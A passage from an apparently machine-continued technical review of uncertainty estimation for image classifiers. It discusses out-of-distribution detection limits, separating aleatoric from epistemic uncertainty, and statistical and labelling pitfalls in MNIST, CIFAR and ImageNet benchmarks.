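They conclude that uncertainty scores and detection answer different questions, and that better scores of the same kind cannot close the gap.

#### Ambiguous images

To support the second premise, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which human annotators had identified objects from several classes. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others. Uncertainty scores distinguished the multi-class photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

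The effect on an ordinary benchmark depends on how common ambiguous images are. AUROC is an average over in-distribution images, so if 5% of them are ambiguous and have an AUROC of 0.6, and the rest have 0.92, the overall AUROC is still 0.90. Softmax confidence has an average AUROC of about 0.90 over the standard out-of-distribution datasets for CIFAR-10. The objection is also weaker when flagged images go to a person, because an ambiguous image deserves a second look whether or not it is in-distribution.

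#### Confident mistakes on foreign images

A simple experiment on CIFAR-10 demonstrates the third premise. Li and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them had nearly the same distribution as on real trucks, so no score based on that confidence could separate the two.

In a second experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance in its feature space detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. The Mahalanobis distance is not an uncertainty score, but information missing from the features would also affect scores based on the logits, which are computed from the same features. Li and colleagues plot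 the overlap between cats and dogs along the two main directions in the features, which doesn't show whether they differ in other directions.

A network trained on only two or three classes is an extreme case, because a network with more classes has to learn more distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore ran an oracle test on larger networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images using the networks' features, then measured its AUROC on new images from the same two sources. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets, even though it had trained on images from the out-of-distribution source, an advantage no real detector has. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible.

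They also found that much of the information in the features goes unused. Detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the feature directions most useful for a particular out-of-distribution dataset. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals, so choosing the best directions requires knowing which out-of-distribution images to expect.

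The oracle test makes it plausible that the networks discard some of what a detector would need, but "irreducible" is too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so its performance bounds only what linear rules can achieve, and both the Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour scores are nonlinear. Information missing from the last layer may also exist in earlier ones.

Pretraining on more varied images is the most promising response to this premise. Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps, but the features of the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still gave an oracle error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They also warn that some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

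Training a classifier on out-of-distribution images also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Outlier exposure, which also trains on extra images, improved detection on most datasets for a CIFAR-10 network but lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes.

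In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) found a related failure outside ordinary photographs. They compared networks that look for prostate tumours in stained tissue with networks that use infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared networks relied mostly on the equivalent of colour and largely ignored texture. When the researchers rejected the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty and measured calibration on the rest, all 11 epistemic scores they tried worked less well for the infrared networks. The researchers suspect that unusual tissue differs mainly in structure, which these networks had not learned to represent. This fits the third premise, although a test based on rejection and calibration is again not specific to epistemic uncertainty.

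#### Epistemic uncertainty and more data

Epistemic uncertainty should be low on ambiguous images, so using it for detection is an obvious reply to the second premise. The fourth premise is meant to block this reply. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including on foreign images. Sale and colleagues used this property to check their epistemic measure, but in Li and colleagues' argument it is a reason not to use the measure for detection.

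They illustrate this with a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from a ResNet-18 and a Laplace approximation for the last layer only. As they added training data, the distribution over weights contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching that of a network with a single set of weights.

This outcome is likely when only the last layer of the model is uncertain, because enough data can determine all of that layer's weights. Networks trained separately from scratch also differ in their features, so two of them can agree on every car and truck but classify dogs differently. Images of cars and trucks don't determine how a network classifies a dog, so training on more of them may not remove the disagreement. However, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* cites work in which epistemic uncertainty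 vanished as networks grew larger, so ensembles of large networks may still lose it.

#### What is left of the objection

The first premise is correct, but a score can be useful without measuring exactly what we want to know. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three out-of-distribution datasets for ImageNet. When the softmax confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted 66.5% of out-of-distribution images on average. That means it flagged about a third of the out-of-distribution images and 5% of the ImageNet ones. This may be worthwhile for a user who would otherwise catch no out-of-distribution images, but not for someone who needs a guarantee.

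Modelling the images themselves does not answer the question exactly either. Li and colleagues point out that the best model of the ordinary data need not be the best detector of foreign data. Suppose that ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that flags points that are improbable under the true distribution of ordinary data has an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's mean is far too low, the detector flags large values, and its AUROC rises to 0.92. The best detector depends on what the foreign data look like, which cannot be learned from the ordinary data.

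A high detection AUROC describes one pair of datasets, so it cannot establish that a score measures unfamiliarity in general. The score may still work in a particular application. Hofman and colleagues themselves cite this argument as a reason not to treat the success of mutual information as universal.

### Separating the two parts in practice

On CIFAR-10, aleatoric and epistemic scores often measure much the same thing, which weakens the case for choosing between them to suit the task. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested several formulas for splitting uncertainty into these two kinds and found that none worked with any of the methods they tried, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports from this benchmark that the aleatoric and epistemic scores of an image had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on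 CIFAR-10. When the scores are this similar, a rejection or detection test can hardly show which kind of uncertainty it rewards.

A high correlation alone does not prove that the split has failed, because an unusual image may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore applies a stricter test, requiring each score to follow the true uncertainty of its own kind and not respond to changes in the other kind. In one of the paper's comparisons, the absolute correlation between the epistemic score and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.312 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for a pretrained one. Pretraining helps detection, but here it made the epistemic score almost entirely a measure of ambiguity.

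The formulas are part of the problem. Under the log loss, the epistemic and aleatoric parts add up to the entropy of the average prediction, which cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes. A large epistemic part therefore limits how large the aleatoric part can be, however ambiguous the image is.

Mutual information also depends on the level of the probabilities, even when the gap between the members stays the same. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.020. If they give 0.75 and 0.95, it is 0.042. The variance is the same in both cases. Sale and colleagues consider this an advantage of variance, because they want epistemic uncertainty to depend only on how far the members are spread out. That preference is a matter of judgement. The second pair can be seen as disagreeing more, because going from 0.75 to 0.95 changes the odds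 from 3:1 to 19:1, a much larger change than going from 0.4 to 0.6.

Without a true value for each part, researchers have to test the estimates on tasks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* checks whether the measure that theory recommends for a task does better than the alternative, and treats the result as a sign of how entangled the two measures are. For aleatoric uncertainty, the recommended task is to predict how much human annotators disagree. A version of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10H has the labels needed for this, but Mucsányi and colleagues note that there is still no standard way to collect such labels, and they found no method whose aleatoric estimates were highly accurate.

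In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 partly artificial datasets for which the correct distribution over models is known, so they can compare a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates directly with true values. The datasets are tables, not images, and the true values depend on how the two kinds of uncertainty are defined, which researchers have not agreed on.

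## What MNIST and CIFAR can and cannot tell apart

The MNIST and CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, but a rejection curve depends mainly on the few that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST makes 50 errors. On another 10,000 digits from the same source, it would make slightly more or fewer by chance. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $N$ images is

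$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.995\times 0.005}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 99.36% to 99.64%. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors, and the standard error is 0.22 points.

### Small gains and few errors

Suppose that 40 of the 50 MNIST errors are among the 200 most uncertain predictions. Rejecting these 200 leaves ten errors in 9,800 predictions, an accuracy of 99.90%. If ten is the long-run average, 95% of such test sets would leave between 4 and 17 errors, or accuracies from 99.83% to 99.96%. The rest of the rejection curve depends on where those ten images rank by uncertainty. Error AUROC is just as sensitive, since moving one of the 50 errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers it by 0.02.

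Raising accuracy from 99.5% to 99.6% means ten fewer errors on 10,000 test images. If each classifier had its own test set of that size, the standard error of the difference would be 0.095 percentage points. We would need about 70,000 images in each test set to detect a true gain of this size four times out of five.

Classifiers normally share a test set, which allows a more sensitive paired test. It ignores the images that both classify correctly and those that both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first classifier gets wrong and $c$ the number that only the second gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each of these $b+c$ images is equally likely to fall on either side, and for large numbers

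$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is roughly normal with standard deviation 1. For small numbers, the binomial distribution gives exact probabilities. If the classifiers share 30 errors, then $b=20$ and $c=10$, and a split at least this uneven has a probability of 10%. If they share 38, then $b=12$ and $c=2$, and the probability is 1.3%. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot run this test without the individual predictions.

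The same test can compare two uncertainty scores for one classifier. Suppose one score leaves 10 errors after 200 rejections and another leaves 14, with 6 in common. The scores differ on 12 errors, split 4 to 8. If the two scores were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time.

Areas under curves need a different procedure, the bootstrap. One draws 10,000 images from the test set with replacement and computes the difference in area between the two methods on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Gogulapati's comparison of confidence and entropy used this procedure.

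Resampling test images doesn't account for randomness in training. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained three small architectures ten times each. A fully connected network reached 99.5% on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points between runs. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 points. If two equally good methods both have a standard deviation of 0.07, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, as large as the gain in the example. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to 0.044. More runs do not reduce the sampling error from the test images, because every run uses the same ones.

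Some measures need more runs than others. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) averaged 25 runs of each method on CIFAR-10. For the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, they reported a detection AUROC of 0.894 ± 0.0006 against CIFAR-100 and 0.944 ± 0.0043 against SVHN, one of the most popular datasets for such tests. The margin is about seven times as wide for SVHN.

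### Wrong labels

Some of the errors counted in a test come from wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten datasets for wrong labels in two stages. They first trained networks so that the predicted probabilities for each test image came from a network that had not trained on that image. A method called confident learning used these probabilities to estimate how often images of each class are labeled as another class, and flagged the images with the least plausible labels. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

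| Test set | Flagged | Wrong labels | Majority chose the network's label | Errors of a typical classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 (0.15%) | 10 | 50, at 99.5% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 | 500, at 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 (5.85%) | 318 | 2,000, at 80% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the workers saw only flagged images. For ImageNet, experts also checked a sample of unflagged images and found label problems in 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. Northcutt and colleagues did not repeat this check on MNIST or CIFAR.

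If a classifier with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST disagrees with all 15 wrong labels, those labels account for 30% of its errors. A few such errors among the most confident predictions can determine which classifier scores better, as in the AURC reversal on CIFAR-10.

Correcting the labels left the accuracy rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the models that agreed best with the original labels did worst on the corrected ones. On ImageNet, the large NASNet model fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models learn systematic labelling mistakes. Part of the reversal is automatic, because a prediction that matches the wrong label cannot match the corrected one. The CIFAR-10 comparison also uses only 18 images.

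### Test images with a copy in the training set

A network may classify a test image correctly because it memorised a nearly identical training image. To look for such pairs, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, trained a small network on each CIFAR dataset and used its features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They found training-set duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images. Including duplicates within the test sets, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates. Most pairs were versions of the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale. Barz and Denzler cite an earlier estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, so the count depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates.

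A ResNet-110 misclassified none of the duplicated images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the collection that CIFAR came from. Across six architectures, the average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, memorisation explains only part of this rise. Deleting the 286 duplicates would raise the ResNet-110's error rate from 5.26% to about 5.41%, but replacing them raised it to 5.77%. The network must have misclassified about one in six of the new images, three times its usual rate, so the replacements were harder than ordinary test images. On CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicates would account for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise.

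The six architectures kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks swapped places, but they had originally differed by 0.01 percentage points, or one image.

Duplicates also affect tests of uncertainty, because a network is usually right and confident about images it has memorised. Duplicates therefore lower the selective risk at low coverage and can hide overconfidence. Suppose a network has 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy on new images, and 100% for both on duplicates. If a tenth of the test images are duplicates, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 5 points to 4.5.

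Copies of test images in pretraining data seem to matter less. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) pretrained networks on up to 300 million images and found that near-duplicates of test images barely affected its results, possibly because the networks had learned those images with the pretraining labels rather than the test labels.

### One label for an ambiguous image

Even a correct label can hide an image's ambiguity. Suppose that 70% of people see a cat in some blurry thumbnails and 30% see a dog. If each label came from one randomly chosen person, a network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 would be calibrated on these images. If the majority chooses the label, every image is labeled "cat". The same network then appears underconfident by 30 points, and a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 appears almost perfectly calibrated.

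*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured this ambiguity by collecting 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each crowd worker classified 200 images, and each image received between 47 and 63 labels. The resulting dataset is CIFAR-10H.

CIFAR-10H allows a direct comparison between a network's probabilities and human label frequencies. Peterson and colleagues computed the log loss averaged over the human labels, where lower is better. The table compares networks fine-tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels with networks fine-tuned on human label frequencies.

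| Network | Human labels: ordinary training | Human labels: trained on frequencies | Single labels: ordinary training | Single labels: trained on frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, pre-activation | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| PyramidNet | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Ordinary training is slightly better for all four networks when judged by single labels, but much worse when judged by human labels. Although log loss is a proper scoring rule, with one label per image it rewards a network for predicting that label, which here was usually the consensus.

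The average log loss against human labels equals the average entropy of those labels plus the KL divergence between the human frequencies and the network's probabilities. The entropy is therefore at most 0.28, the lowest loss in the table, so the ordinary PyramidNet's divergence from the human frequencies was at least 0.23.

Human label frequencies only approximate the true probabilities. With 51 labels per image, a frequency of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.06. The frequencies also depend on how carefully people look at thumbnails when asked to answer quickly.

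Ambiguous images are a minority in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computed a label uncertainty score from CIFAR-10H, and more than 80% of the test images scored below 0.1. Misclassified images tended to score higher, so ambiguity is more common among the images that a classifier should reject.

*From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and describes standard image datasets as having essentially no aleatoric uncertainty. It adds some by randomly swapping labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the dataset's usual numbering, these pairs are automobile and horse, cat and ship, and bird and dog. People would rarely confuse the classes in each pair, so a score that does well on this noise may still fail to detect the ambiguity in a blurry photograph.

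### Digits made to be ambiguous

MNIST has even fewer unclear images, so Mukhoti and colleagues generated some with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They blended the codes of two different digits to produce images that resemble both. They drew each label at random from the probabilities predicted by networks trained on MNIST. These images make up Ambiguous-MNIST, and Dirty-MNIST combines them with ordinary MNIST.

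On the combined dataset, softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it could take almost any value on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing. A high entropy could therefore mean either an ambiguous digit or an image that isn't a digit, a problem that is hard to see on MNIST alone. The density of training images near an image's features separated digits from clothing, at least in a ResNet-18 trained with a constraint that keeps its features sensitive to changes in the input. In LeNet and VGG-16, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

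*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls Dirty-MNIST the main community standard for testing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian networks. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by how well a score separates MNIST from Ambiguous-MNIST, and epistemic uncertainty by how well a score separates both from Fashion-MNIST. But versions of Dirty-MNIST differ. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses 70,000 test images, of which 60,000 are ambiguous, so its test accuracy mostly reflects performance on ambiguous digits and can't be compared with accuracy on a more even mixture.

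The labels may also fail to match what people see. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to re-annotate subsets of MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. About six people annotated each image, answering for each of the ten digits whether the image showed it, with "unsure" as an option. The majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. The researchers also found 1,392 duplicates among 12,000 Ambiguous-MNIST images, some of them shared between training and test data.

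The 3% for MNIST is 20 times the rate Northcutt and colleagues found, but the two rates measure different things. Pavlovic and colleagues annotated only a subset, and they counted every image for which the majority of annotators chose a different label from the original, including digits that the writer meant as a 7 but most annotators read as a 1.

They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the human frequencies. The table gives results for LeNet on images whose annotators disagreed. KL divergence measures the distance from the human frequencies to the network's probabilities.

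| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST divergence | Ambiguous-MNIST accuracy | Ambiguous-MNIST divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human frequencies | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On MNIST, training on human frequencies raised accuracy by less than three percentage points but reduced the divergence by 70%. On Ambiguous-MNIST, Pavlovic and colleagues found that the network trained on the original labels was 88% accurate against those labels but only 56% accurate against the human majority. A score that does well on these generated labels may therefore be reproducing another network's uncertainty. The human frequencies are also rough, since a frequency of 0.7 from six annotators has a standard error of 0.19.

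### Whether rankings carry over to ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* ran the same methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five random seeds each. On nine of 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.5 or lower, and the paper warns against using CIFAR-10 performance to estimate ImageNet performance. The ASH detector's results in the OpenOOD benchmark were also inconsistent across datasets.

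The low correlations have more than one possible cause. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet and the ImageNet experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50, so the architecture and training changed along with the data. Many methods were also nearly tied, so small random differences could have reordered them. On ImageNet, most error AUROCs were within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Whatever the cause, a method's rank on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet.

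Some broader findings also differed between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. As ImageNet images became more corrupted, accuracy fell below 25%, but error AUROC stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, both fell. Whether uncertainty scores seem to fail on corrupted images therefore depends on which dataset is used. Aleatoric and epistemic scores, however, were highly correlated on both datasets.

Results can differ even between the two small datasets. Linander and colleagues found that a fully connected network's accuracy followed its predictive entropy closely on greyscale CIFAR-10 but less closely on MNIST.

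Larger datasets also leave more errors to compare. Galil and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a selective risk of about 0.5% at 80% coverage, which is about 40 errors among 8,000 answers. Their best ImageNet transformer was 95% accurate at the same coverage, which on the 50,000 validation images is about 2,000 errors among 40,000 answers.

### What comparisons report in 2026

Recent CIFAR comparisons report more than the early ones did, but they still leave out sources of error or give methods unequal resources. Ray and Srivastava compare their method, VOLTA, with ten others on CIFAR-10. They report accuracy, two proper scores, ECE with 15 equal-width bins, AURC and several detection measures. They set aside 10,000 training images for tuning and use three random seeds with t-tests.

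With three runs per method, a standard t-test needs a difference of 2.8 standard errors to reach the 5% level. Ten independent comparisons with no real differences have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The tests treat the 10,000 test images as fixed.

A larger problem is that VOLTA uses features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, while the main baselines use a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. VOLTA's ECE was 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the others. This gap is far above the noise floor of ECE, but it could come from the pretraining. The pretrained features also stay the same across seeds, so only the layers added on top vary between runs.

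They also define excess AURC in an unusual way, subtracting the error rate times the accuracy instead of the AURC of a perfect ordering. At VOLTA's accuracy of 86.4%, the first is 0.118 and the second is 0.010, so their values are not comparable with those in other papers.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports average detection AUROCs to four decimals for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The proposed detector, GOEN, reaches 0.9483, compared with 0.8967 for a nearest-neighbour score and 0.8827 for a deep ensemble. Adding a training loss that pulls each class's features together lowers GOEN's AUROC to 0.9366. Every network except the ensemble's members used random seed 42. Fixing the seed lets others repeat the run, but it doesn't show how much the AUROCs would change with another seed.

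The tuning data matter more here. GOEN's final stage trains on 5,000 images from the SVHN test set, and the evaluation uses the other 21,032 as one of its three out-of-distribution datasets. The two parts share no images, but training on SVHN still gives GOEN an advantage that the nearest-neighbour score and the ensemble did not have. GOEN's average AUROC therefore combines results on one familiar source with results on two unfamiliar ones.

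The intervals in Gogulapati's comparison account for the choice of test images but not the randomness of training, which is the opposite gap from VOLTA's. Resampling both the training runs and the test images would account for both, and publishing each run's predictions would let readers do this themselves.
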